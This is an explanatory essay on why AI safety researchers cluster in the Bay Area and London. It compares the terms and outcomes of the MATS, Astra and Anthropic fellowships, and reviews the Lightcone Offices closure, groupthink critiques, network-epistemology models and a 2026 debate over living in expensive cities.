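# The concentration of AI safety talent in the Bay Area and London

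## Three fellowships, their rules about place, and where their fellows go

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Some train, test and monitor models, while others work on law and policy. The field is small, and much of it is based in a few cities, especially Berkeley, San Francisco and London, as are the best-known fellowships for newcomers. Critics say this concentration excludes people who cannot move and leads those who do move to think alike. Defenders say researchers learn faster, and find jobs and raise money more easily, when they work near each other. The fellowships matter to both sides because many newcomers enter the field through them.

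### The hubs and how they formed

In this debate, a hub is a city where many safety organisations, funders and researchers work close together. San Francisco has the headquarters of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the frontier labs, which build the most capable models. Across the bay, Berkeley has Redwood Research and METR, nonprofits that work on controlling and measuring such models, and Constellation, a research centre where staff from many organisations share an office. London has Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office like Constellation. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme, runs out of LISA, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory of ways into the field.

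Funders mix with researchers in these buildings. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists 34 mentors in strategy and governance, 13 of whom work at Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Constellation also reports more than 300 visitors a week. A newcomer having lunch there may well sit across from someone who decides on grants. This access is a large part of why defenders value the hubs, and it is also part of what worries critics.

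In *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki entry last edited in 2020, Ruby traces the Bay Area's head start to February 2005, when the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved there. The institute said at the time that it wanted better contact with donors and a supply of staff and collaborators. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff went on to start Open Philanthropy, completed its move from New York in February 2013. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and 2017, then left for the UK in 2019. In London, Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

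Ruby also cites early evidence that moving helps. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning in the Bay Area, reported in 2017 that having moved there because of the centre was among the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". This evidence is weak because the centre was judging its own alumni, and people who move for a cause were probably more committed already.

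Nobody seems to have published a sound count of safety researchers by city. Some machine-written wikis give percentages, but these are not evidence. A proper count would need a definition of "safety researcher", a list of people who meet it, and an address for each. Anyone can, however, check where the organisations have their offices and what the training programmes require of the people they admit.

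### What each programme asks

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) pairs fellows with mentors from labs and nonprofits for a 12-week research project. Its Winter 2027 programme runs from January 19 to April 10, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page lists the current terms. Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship, whose present cohort lasts from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* call gives the terms, and the strategy and governance stream has the same pay, location and visa rules. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows spend four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposes and supervises. Anthropic (2026) last published its full location and visa rules in a July posting, and they match those from January.

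| | MATS | Astra | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks; a further 6 or 12 months for selected fellows | About five months | Four months, with possible extension |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel | $8,400 a month | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week |
| City | Berkeley or London | Berkeley; LISA in London for UK-based fellows | Shared workspaces in Berkeley and London |
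| Remote work | Case by case, depending mainly on the mentor | Rare cases | Yes, from within the US, UK or Canada |
| Part-time | 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates | No | No |
| Visas | J-1 for Berkeley; no support for London | J-1, and F-1 for students at US universities | None; fellows need their own work authorisation |

The J-1 is a US exchange-visitor visa. Work authorisation is the legal right to take paid work in a country, through citizenship, residence or a visa. Astra's stipend is roughly $1,940 a week, more than MATS pays, but Constellation does not list housing among the benefits, and rent in Berkeley could easily exceed the difference. Anthropic pays about twice as much as either.

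MATS "strongly" encourages people to come in person because much of the value lies in daily contact with the cohort and with others in the field. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, a separate scheme for people who already work full-time on safety, has a stricter rule for the same reason. It does not allow remote participation and expects visitors to work on site at least three days a week on average, because Constellation sees working in person with more than 100 researchers as one of the main benefits. Economists call this kind of gain agglomeration, the extra productivity that people or firms get from being near others in the same line of work.

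MATS relaxes the rule once a fellow is established. After the 12 weeks, fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for an extension, which provides a stipend, housing and compute. About 80% of recent applicants got in. MATS prefers that they spend the extension in Berkeley, London or Washington, but they can work remotely if their mentor agrees. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) job advertisement describes recent extension cohorts of 70 to 80 fellows, some of them in cities around the world. MATS seems to think that proximity matters most at the start, when a researcher has no collaborators yet. That would make the first 12 weeks, which also determine who gets in, the hardest part to move online.

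MATS tells applicants who have trouble getting a US visa that it can probably place them in its London office instead, but that it offers no visa support for London. The offer therefore helps only applicants who can already live and do research in the UK. MATS says in the same advertisement that it cannot currently sponsor UK work visas for its own staff either.

Location rules vary among Anthropic's newer schemes. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, for philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars, requires existing authorisation to work in the United States, so British and Canadian residents without it are ineligible, although the main programme is open to them. The Anthropic Residency, for senior people from other technical fields, is preferably based in San Francisco but can be remote, especially for shorter placements.

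### Three applicants

Three hypothetical people could all do the research: an engineer in Bengaluru with no right to work outside India, a parent in Manchester with British citizenship, and a mid-career programmer in Toronto with only Canadian citizenship.

The engineer can apply to MATS and Astra. Either would support a J-1 visa for Berkeley, though a US consulate would still have to grant it, and MATS would pay for the flight and housing. To go to London, the engineer would have to get a visa without help. The engineer could stay in Bengaluru with MATS if a mentor agreed, but Astra would be very unlikely to allow it. The engineer can't join the Anthropic programme, even remotely, because fellows must have work authorisation in the US, the UK or Canada and be in that country for the duration.

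For the parent in Manchester, the order is reversed. Anthropic would take a full-time fellow working from home, and would only ask how often they could come to the London workspace. MATS would offer a place in London with housing, so the parent would have to spend weeknights away from the children for 12 weeks or move the whole family. MATS might also agree to remote work, and it mentions family obligations as a good reason to ask. It might allow an exceptionally strong candidate to work a 20-hour week as well. Astra would offer a desk at LISA for about five months of full-time work. The parent wouldn't need a visa for any of the three as long as they stayed in the UK.

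The programmer in Toronto can join Anthropic's programme from home, with a stipend of C$4,300 a week, but there is no shared workspace in Canada. Like the engineer, the programmer needs a J-1 visa to join MATS or Astra in Berkeley. Astra's second site, LISA, is only for fellows already in the UK, and MATS's London office would require a UK visa that MATS does not arrange. MATS does not let J-1 holders participate part-time, so a programmer who wants to do MATS and keep half of an existing job would have to persuade MATS and a mentor to accept a part-time fellow in Toronto.

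If MATS and Constellation opened offices in Manchester, Toronto and Bengaluru, the parent's difficulty would disappear, as would most of the programmer's. The engineer could attend both programmes without leaving home but would still be ineligible for Anthropic's. If the offices stayed where they are and all three people instead had the right to work in the US, the UK and Canada, the engineer would become eligible for Anthropic's programme but would have to move to one of those countries, where any town would do. The parent would gain nothing that matters, because their difficulty isn't legal. The concentration of safety work in expensive cities therefore explains the parent's difficulty well but explains little of the engineer's exclusion from Anthropic's programme, which results from a hiring rule that Anthropic could keep wherever it opened offices.

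Even when a fellowship arranges the visa, the fellow still has a lot to organize. One recent MATS fellow, living in South Africa, decided around July 2025 to commit fully to technical safety research, and hoped to win a place before quitting a job and selling everything in the flat. Several fellowships turned the applicant down before MATS said yes in mid-November. The fellow resigned the following Monday and told the landlady that the flat would be empty in six weeks. The move went well. The fellow and a co-author gave the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium and submitted a paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. But the offer guaranteed only 12 weeks of funding, and without an extension or a job afterwards, the fellow would have had no work or home to return to. This year's calendar is just as tight, with offers in early to mid-November and a start on January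 19. A person of any nationality with school-age children or a mortgage would find that hard to manage.

cleverhack relays an estimate from May 2026 that selective full-time programmes accept around 3 to 10% of applicants and part-time remote ones accept closer to 20%, while the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. The Anthropic programme has the loosest rule on remote work and, on these figures, is the hardest to enter.

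### Where the fellows end up

All three programmes publish favourable figures on what their fellows did next. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort hold full-time safety jobs, at employers including Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American government institutes. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. That is perhaps sixty or seventy people, which is a large intake for a field this size.

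In January 2026, Anthropic said that "over 40%" of fellows receive an offer, and in July it put the share at 25 to 50%, depending on the cohort. These figures are compatible with the share who join, since some people decline. They also show that the programme works partly as a long job interview, and Anthropic tells applicants that a strong performance may indicate a good fit for a full-time role.

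It is unclear how much of this success the programmes caused, because they choose people who were already likely to find work in the field and none of them reports what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. Constellation's published testimonials do show how a fellowship can lead to a job. Aryan Bhatt came to Astra to work with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, took a job at Redwood, and now runs a team there and is listed as an Astra mentor. Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra on the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and then co-founded an organisation. Constellation chose these examples, but they illustrate its defenders' claim that jobs come from working near people.

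The broadest outside review of fellowship alumni is by Christopher Clay, who went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows by hand. They came from nine programmes: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBS. MATS is the largest, with 218 people, and the review doesn't cover Astra or the Anthropic programme. Clay mainly wanted to know how people move from one fellowship to another. He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one. Of all the fellows, 12.4% had done another beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. For MATS the figures were 15.1% before and 6.9% after, which fits its reputation as a fellowship people do after others. Among technical programmes, its strongest link was with SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, and 13 people moved directly between the two.

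Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, some 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. This matters because many in the field fear that safety training supplies staff to the companies whose products they worry about. Clay produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted as working in safety, and asks readers to treat the results as directional. The total share of alumni employed by the labs must be higher, because the estimate leaves out the labs' safety staff. The estimate also does not show whether those 30 people would have gone to a lab anyway. It does not cover Anthropic's fellowship, where the concern is most pressing because the fellowship now has workstreams in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, and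 Anthropic describes some fellows' projects as focused on capabilities.

These figures cannot settle whether the fellowships pull people towards the hubs. Neither Clay's published results nor the programmes' own show where alumni live. To measure a pull, someone would have to record where each fellow lived before applying and again a year or two after finishing, and ideally do the same for applicants who just missed a place. Most of the employers that Constellation lists have their main offices in the Bay Area or London, but this is only weak evidence of a pull because the list doesn't give the number of fellows at each. Anthropic comes closest to offering real evidence, since more than a third of its past fellows joined the company and it says that most of its full-time research roles require relocation to San Francisco. The programmer who spent four months as a fellow in Toronto would probably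 have to move if hired, though Anthropic does sponsor visas for its staff. Anthropic has not said how many of the fellows who joined already lived in the Bay Area.

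## The closing of the Lightcone Offices and the charge of groupthink

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on risks to human survival. Some early MATS fellows did their research there. Lightcone closed the offices on March 24, 2023. They had plenty of users, but the people running them had come to doubt that the community inside was doing good. Some of their doubts concerned the effects of having so many people from one field in the same building. Other critics have since argued more broadly that the hubs make safety researchers think alike.

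### The office and its cost

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gives the offices' costs in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a LessWrong post that reprints messages he and his colleague Ben Pace had sent to the office's users. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000, for a total of about $110,000 a month excluding staff time, which Habryka put at about $75,000 a year. He thought the rent was one and a half times what it needed to be. Lightcone had started in a WeWork so that it could open within three weeks, and then spent about a year deciding where to move.

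Between 500 and 600 people, including guests and partygoers, used the office while it was open, and somewhat more than 100 had more or less permanent access. The cost per regular member was therefore at most about $1,100 a month, including food. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, and MATS fellows came for two and a half months at a time.

### Why Lightcone closed it

The main reasons for closing the offices had little to do with location. Habryka had assumed that effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its neighbours in AI safety were roughly on track, so helping them grow was good for the world. He was already losing confidence in this when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022. FTX's founder had been one of EA's biggest donors, and Habryka thought the fraud did not depart far from the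 wider community's attitude to honesty.

He also feared that safety researchers had sped up the technology that worried them. They had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots commercially useful, and their ideas had played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Pace added that more and more newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. All of these worries would have applied to the same people in an office in another city.

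Other complaints do concern the office or Berkeley itself. In October 2022, before FTX fell, Habryka wrote that inner-circle dynamics in the Bay Area had become a lot worse since Lightcone and Constellation opened and more money and status arrived. He worried about being left out of important gatherings, even though he ran one of the two offices. He had also given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he thought "was probably a terrible mistake".

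Pace's account of admissions shows how an office like this can become insular, with members mostly hearing, hiring and funding one another. Lightcone invited people whose work it respected and people in good standing in the EA world, for instance because they had a major funder or many readers. It kept out people who would repel other users or who had broken important norms. Pace said good standing had dominated his choices over the last 12 months. A funder's approval could therefore help someone get a desk, which brought daily contact with others whom funders had approved.

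Habryka's list also contains the most direct testimony for the charge of groupthink. Many people in the field had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in the current social environment, and that getting out of Berkeley, or away from the core of the community, had improved their thinking. Habryka did not know whether evidence supported this. People who leave a place have a motive to believe they were right to go, and those who stayed and thrived had no occasion to report it. The testimony also combines leaving Berkeley with withdrawing from the core of the community, which a researcher can do without moving, by skipping its parties. Habryka also suspected his own motives, and wondered whether he just felt alienated because his social world had become more professional.

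One of Pace's complaints was that few new projects had come out of the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He named some exceptions, including a series of maths talks and the teams working on an approach called shard theory, but he thought most users did not invest much in each other. If he is right, the case for hubs is weaker, because a desk among 100 researchers does not by itself produce the collaborations that Constellation's testimonials describe. The fellows in those testimonials also had mentors, which may have mattered more than having lunch with other researchers.

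### What Lightcone built instead

Lightcone originally planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, but turned the site into Lighthaven, a campus that mostly hosts conferences and programmes. A LessWrong reader later asked how the team could call a shared office possibly harmful in early 2023 and then make a campus its priority in early 2025.

Lightcone replied that people at Lighthaven are less inclined to flatter their hosts because the campus charges for most things. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, are permanent residents. Lightcone chooses them more carefully than it chose the office's members, but it considers the campus much less insular because it also holds large events with people from neighbouring communities. Pace's 2023 messages had already described something similar, a continuing festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a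 small office for independent researchers. Lightcone added that it regretted investing in that particular community, but had never concluded that in-person space was unimportant.

The people who relayed the reports about getting out of Berkeley stayed there themselves. This is only weak evidence that the city is good for thinking, because they already had a site and staff there. But the closure was clearly not a rejection of in-person work, since they went on to run Lighthaven, an in-person venue in Berkeley.

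### Two later critiques

One later critic on LessWrong shares the field's fears about AI but thinks it loses political allies by being based in Berkeley, which is overwhelmingly on the left. The critic argues that safety researchers there seldom meet classical liberals or conservatives except as opponents, and that anyone who treated such people as equals would risk friends, grants and status. As a result, the critic says, researchers never learn to describe the risk in terms these groups already care about, such as an unaccountable sovereign above voters, courts and markets. The critic cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who appeared on EconTalk, an economics podcast with many free-market listeners, and gave much the same account of runaway optimizers that he gives other audiences.

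The critic also points to a search for a new headquarters some years ago. In about 160 comments, people discussed walks, food delivery, ticks and mosquitoes, but almost nobody asked what sort of people the staff would never meet. The choice came down to Berkeley or Bellingham, a small city in Washington State. The critic would have looked at Boston for its universities, courts and financiers. But Boston also votes heavily Democratic, and Yudkowsky could have given the same interview from there. An argument about American conservatives also doesn't apply much to London. The critic's other proposal, to make someone responsible for talking to these groups in their own language, seems more promising and wouldn't require anyone to move.

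In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, Celia Ford describes how safety researchers turned away from universities, which lacked computing power and published slowly, and built a separate world with its own training, funders and forums. Ford's complaint is that funders and researchers there also share friends, partners and a handful of buildings, so they may mistake agreement for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. Ford's example is METR, whose founder and several researchers came from frontier labs, and which has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

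By then, Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford discloses. Ford doesn't seem to have gone easy on Coefficient Giving, but the funding supports the article's point about the field's dependence on one grantmaker, since even journalists covering that dependence rely on the same grantmaker.

Living near each other matters for some of what Ford describes. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Ford that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than "a random person from the internet". But much of the rest would continue if the field dispersed. Researchers who moved to Lisbon, for example, would still apply to the same grantmaker and post on the same forum. Ford also cites three reasons that researchers outside academia gave David Krueger,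 a professor in Montreal, for not publishing at ordinary machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the first has anything to do with living near each other, and it could also be true of people who work together online.

An older version of the charge, made on the EA Forum, was that insiders thought newcomers weren't worth talking to until they had absorbed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's writing, and that people with the same few sources are likely to make the same mistakes. One researcher replied that he had started working on safety before reading Bostrom, and despite disliking the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Another commenter pointed out that many leading researchers knew these arguments and accepted only parts of them. That is a good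 reply to the claim that everyone in the field holds the same doctrine, but a weaker one to the worry that everyone starts from the same questions.

### Has the research narrowed?

Ford's main example of a dominant idea is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network reaches its answers by analysing its internal computation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. But the same people gave very different answers when asked what mistakes the safety movement had made, and some complained that it relied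 too much on theoretical argument. This is some evidence against groupthink, which would probably have made it harder for them to find fault with their own movement.

Enthusiasm has since cooled at two of the labs that did most to spread it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems on which it could measure progress. The following year, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had wanted to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now favoured work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text will miss more, and that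 some models have misbehaved in ways that call for an investigation of what they were computing at the time.

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams both gave technical reasons for revising a programme in which they had invested heavily. Anthropic's change came a year after Google DeepMind's and was in the same direction, which may raise suspicions of groupthink. But if grantmakers and lab leaders did make the original idea dominant, their influence did not stop the people closest to the work from changing their approach.

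None of this shows whether researchers get their topics from living in a hub. Fellowship projects offer a better way to find out. In December 2026 Garg, who had been applying for similar positions, published *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. MATS and Pivotal mostly bring their fellows to a hub, while SPAR and AI Safety Camp work online, so labels like these can be used to compare residential and remote programmes. If both offer much the same mix of themes, fellows do not need to move to Berkeley or London to end up with those topics, and location is a weak explanation for any similarity in what researchers work on.

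Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because mentors propose the projects and the mentors of a remote programme may live in a hub. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, from Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio, concerns the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In another, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, look for internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model. A student in Nairobi could work on that Berkeley topic without living in Berkeley. To separate the effect of place from the effect of the mentor, someone would have to record where both mentors and fellows live, and compare mentors inside and outside the hubs.

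### Models of close-knit research groups

Philosophers have used mathematical models to study whether a close-knit group is more likely to go wrong. In 2007 Kevin Zollman used a model from two economists to study how much scientists should know of each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model and reruns it under many more conditions.

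Researchers in the model choose between two methods. Method A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Method B is new, and its true success rate is 0.5 + φ, where φ is a small positive number. The researchers know only that the rate is either 0.5 + φ or 0.5 − φ. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better method. In every round, those whose belief is above 0.5 try B *n* times and the rest use A. They then look at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a batch of *n* trials of B has *k* successes, the rule multiplies the odds in favour of B by

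((0.5 + φ) / (0.5 − φ))^(2*k* − *n*).

The odds rise if B worked more than half the time in that batch and fall if it worked less. Zollman set φ at 0.001 and *n* at 1,000, so B succeeds 501 times in a batch on average, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. In roughly 46% of batches, B succeeds fewer than 500 times and looks worse than A.

If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky batches early on can push the whole group's belief below 0.5. They all switch to A, which teaches them nothing about B, so they never discover their mistake. If the same people stand in a ring and each hears only from their two neighbours, the unlucky batches mislead only a few of them. Others go on testing B, and their results can eventually bring the rest back. Zollman found that sparse networks like the ring settle on the truth more often, but more slowly.

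Rosenstock and colleagues ran each setting at least 10,000 times and found that the advantage of sparse networks is fragile. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, it is less than two percentage points when B works 51% of the time. It is gone at 52.5%, where only about one batch in twenty makes B look worse than A. The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original φ, the ring found the better method in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group 20. Sparse networks help noticeably only when few researchers, with little data, compare methods that are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers stubbornly keep testing the unpopular option while everyone goes on sharing results.

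In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety of opinion helps on hard problems and matters little on easy ones. He also cites laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members saw less of each other's attempts.

Some questions in AI safety are surely hard in this sense. Nobody can yet run a decisive trial of a method for controlling systems far more capable than today's, and few people work on any one proposal. But the links in Zollman's model represent the sharing of results, and safety researchers post many of theirs online. Someone who moved from Berkeley to Bengaluru could read the same papers on the same day. Spreading researchers out geographically would leave them almost as connected as before, so the model gives little support to the case against hubs even where its conditions hold.

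Social pressure is a more plausible way for a shared building to do harm. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models groups in which some researchers also want to act as their neighbours do. This desire to conform makes members less likely to choose the better option and makes the shape of the network matter, whereas groups without it most often reach the correct consensus whatever the network's shape. This fits Habryka's worries about inner circles better than Zollman's model does. But people also apply social pressure online. Habryka reports that several influential people, none of whom had left a comment arguing the point, asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation, over subjects such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously.

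People can also make the same mistake without wanting to conform, if they see what others choose but not why. Zollman gives the example of a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's evidence, and the second announcement makes red slightly more likely. So the fourth person says red, and so does everyone after them, even if most of the marbles are blue. A newcomer who picks a research topic because a funder has backed it or a lab has hired for it is in a similar position. Ford credits LessWrong with detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely host. Such discussion helps here because it reveals people's reasons as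 well as their choices.

Unequal influence can also make a group less accurate. Zollman describes models in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of their neighbours. If everyone starts out equally reliable, the group does best when everyone has the same number of connections. In two experiments, group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. The models imply that a hundred researchers who all talk to each other over lunch are at less risk of error than a hundred in different cities who all defer to the same grantmaker.

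## The 2026 dispute over moving to an expensive city

In July 2026, matthes (2026) wrote *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* in response to people who kept urging the author to move to the Bay Area. Most of them wanted the author to work on AI safety, though the same advice had spread among people working on animal welfare. Several people who replied to the piece had lived both in a hub and elsewhere.

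### The case for a cheaper city

The post is for people who can do most of their work from anywhere. If they pay less for housing, they can afford to start an organisation that might fail, search longer for a job, or spend months learning something before anyone pays them for it. When funding ends after 12 weeks, a MATS fellow living in a cheap city could look for the next position much longer than one living in Berkeley.

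The example is Sheffield, about two hours from London by train, where matthes bought a one-bedroom flat near the central station for £70,000 ($92,000). The author likes London perhaps 50% more, mostly for its EA co-working spaces, but says housing there costs three to six times as much. At that ratio, a similar flat would cost between £210,000 and £420,000.

More contentiously, matthes argues that people overestimate what they gain from living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. matthes concedes that this is hard to measure, and relies on several years in Oxford, visits to other hubs, and friends who live in them. Many of those friends work from home most days, go to two or fewer EA events a month, and barely talk to anyone when they use a co-working space. An organiser of rationalist meetups has described a similar pattern on LessWrong, in which people move to Berkeley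 after a wonderful weekend at a conference there, then find that half of their new friends had flown in from other cities.

However, matthes thinks a hub may be worth the money for people early in their careers, people whose team already works in one place, people who lose motivation without like-minded company, and people who benefit hugely from hearing rumours slightly sooner, as some in AI safety do. These exceptions cover most applicants to the fellowships and most staff at the frontier labs, so the advice applies best to an established researcher who works alone or for a remote employer. Henry Stanley, a commenter, doubted that many people have a job they can do from anywhere, and matthes admitted to being unsure.

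### The replies

In the highest-scoring reply, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the cost of living is usually small compared with what people gain in productivity, information and knowing what to work on. Stein-Perlman acknowledged not giving reasons for this view, but other commenters did.

Lorenzo Buonanno used to agree with the post but had recently come to disagree. Buonanno argued that people in expensive cities can often earn more, and that even a self-funded researcher there may influence enough of other people's money to outweigh the rent. Buonanno also thought the anecdote about idle co-workers supported the opposite conclusion, since one or two events a month come to 10 or 20 a year, and a few good conversations a week also add up.

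ElliotTep spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before moving home to Melbourne, and suspects "a large drop in impact" since then. One or two conferences a year have not replaced the deeper connections and chance conversations at work. This is only one person's impression, but people who leave are usually biased the other way. Nuno Sempere, who moved to Paraguay and saves 80 to 90% of earnings there, used the money to get Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, through its early days. matthes hopes savings will let people take this kind of risk. Yet Sempere thinks living in the US might have done more good if it had led to more fundraising and more coordination with donors.

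Neither example is very informative about Sheffield. ElliotTep thinks living outside a hub is less of a disadvantage in the same country and time zone as many employers than in Melbourne, where meetings are hard to schedule and few organisations will hire. Tristan Katz pointed out that London is unusually easy to reach from elsewhere in England, and that someone living outside San Francisco would not have the same access.

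Austin made the boldest claim for the hubs, using a toy model in which people can at most save everything they now spend, but might increase their earnings or impact tenfold or more by moving to the boomtown of their field. For AI safety, Austin recommends Berkeley or London. The limits in the model are real, but they don't show how likely the tenfold gain is. Living cheaply may also give people a chance of a very large success if it lets them try something no funder would back, and Austin accepts that this is the best argument for living cheaply.

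In a side dispute about pay, matthes asked whether employers create odd incentives when they pay people less for doing the same job from a cheaper place. Stanley, who used to run a fintech start-up, replied that an employer who believes in working together should pay people extra for coming in. matthes answered that the adjustment is usually a percentage of salary, while rent is not. If the hub adds 20% to pay and $15,000 a year to living costs, a junior on $60,000 gets $12,000 more and ends up $3,000 worse off, while a senior colleague on $200,000 gets $40,000 more and ends up $25,000 better off. Such a rule would encourage junior staff to live elsewhere, though even the post's author thinks they have the most to gain from a hub.

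### Why organisations don't leave on their own

An older defence of the hubs is meant to hold even if they are in the wrong places. In 2022 an EA Forum writer proposed centring the American community on the East Coast, between Boston and Washington, because it has more top universities and is closer to policymakers. One commenter who liked the East Coast replied that the Bay Area works as a Schelling point, a place people choose because they expect others to choose it. The commenter thought that somewhere cheap and well connected, such as Barcelona, might have been a better start, but that an organisation that moved there now would no longer be near funders and other organisations. A joint move would take each organisation weeks or months of work.

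An invented example shows how this can trap everyone. Ten organisations each gain one point for every other organisation in their city, and three points for being in Barcelona. With all ten in Berkeley, each has nine points. If they all moved to Barcelona, each would have twelve, but the first to move alone would drop to three. According to another commenter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute abandoned its plan to move to Bellingham because the established community was too important to leave.

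A LessWrong user once suggested copying a group of libertarians who pledged to move to a single American state after 20,000 people had signed. A similar pledge could in principle get the ten organisations to Barcelona, but Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to leave San Francisco to lower safety nonprofits' rent, and many safety researchers want to be near the two companies. Moving also might not get rid of the inner circles that Habryka complained of. The commenter who defended the Bay Area as a meeting point preferred Boston's looser social hierarchy, but expected a hierarchy like Berkeley's to form there if Boston boomed.

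This argument is stronger for organisations than for individuals. A grantmaker that left Berkeley would take away a reason for others to stay, whereas one researcher who left for Sheffield would hardly affect the people who remained in the hub. The argument is also a better explanation of why a hub lasts than of why a particular person should pay to live there.

### What the move has to be worth

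The commenter Jo_ alternates between expensive hubs and a city with two other EAs, where relatives provide a room. Jo_ was spending a few months in San Francisco, sleeping in a very cheap shared flat and living on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. This cost about $1,100 a month more than living outside a hub in Europe, and the office membership accounted for over half of the difference.

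As a rough illustration, the extra $1,100 a month comes to $13,200 a year, about 13% of the $100,800 that Constellation's stipend for Astra fellows would come to over a year. If pay is a fair measure of what the work is worth, living in San Francisco has to make a year's work about 13% more valuable to justify the extra cost. If the work is worth twice the pay, 6.5% is enough. Jo_ found that the office helped productivity a lot, even apart from the networking, but was not confident that it was worth $1,100 a month.

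The same calculation makes Austin's argument more precise. A tenfold increase would add nine times the value of an ordinary year, so about a one in seventy chance of one would offset the 13%. Someone who believes that moving offers such a chance should probably move, even if the most likely result is no gain, but it is hard to find any evidence that the chance is that high.

Moving can cost a family much more. Parents with two children cannot live as Jo_ does, and might easily pay $4,000 more a month for a larger home and childcare. This assumed figure comes to $48,000 a year, or 48% of the same pay, before counting any income a partner gives up by moving. Jo_ also thought the advice to avoid hubs matters most for people who want to start a family or settle down, because they can lock themselves into much larger costs.

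The calculation changes again during a fellowship. MATS covers its fellows' housing, meals and travel, so a single person with no rent at home may spend less in Berkeley than before. Astra fellows generally find their own housing, but they get a desk at Constellation, which was the larger part of Jo_'s extra spending. A fellow who lived as frugally as Jo_ would need a gain of less than 7%.

If most of the benefit of a hub comes in the first one to three months, newcomers could get most of it from a funded 12-week fellowship and then go home. ElliotTep's experience suggests that the benefit lasts longer, since ElliotTep still needed London after four years there.

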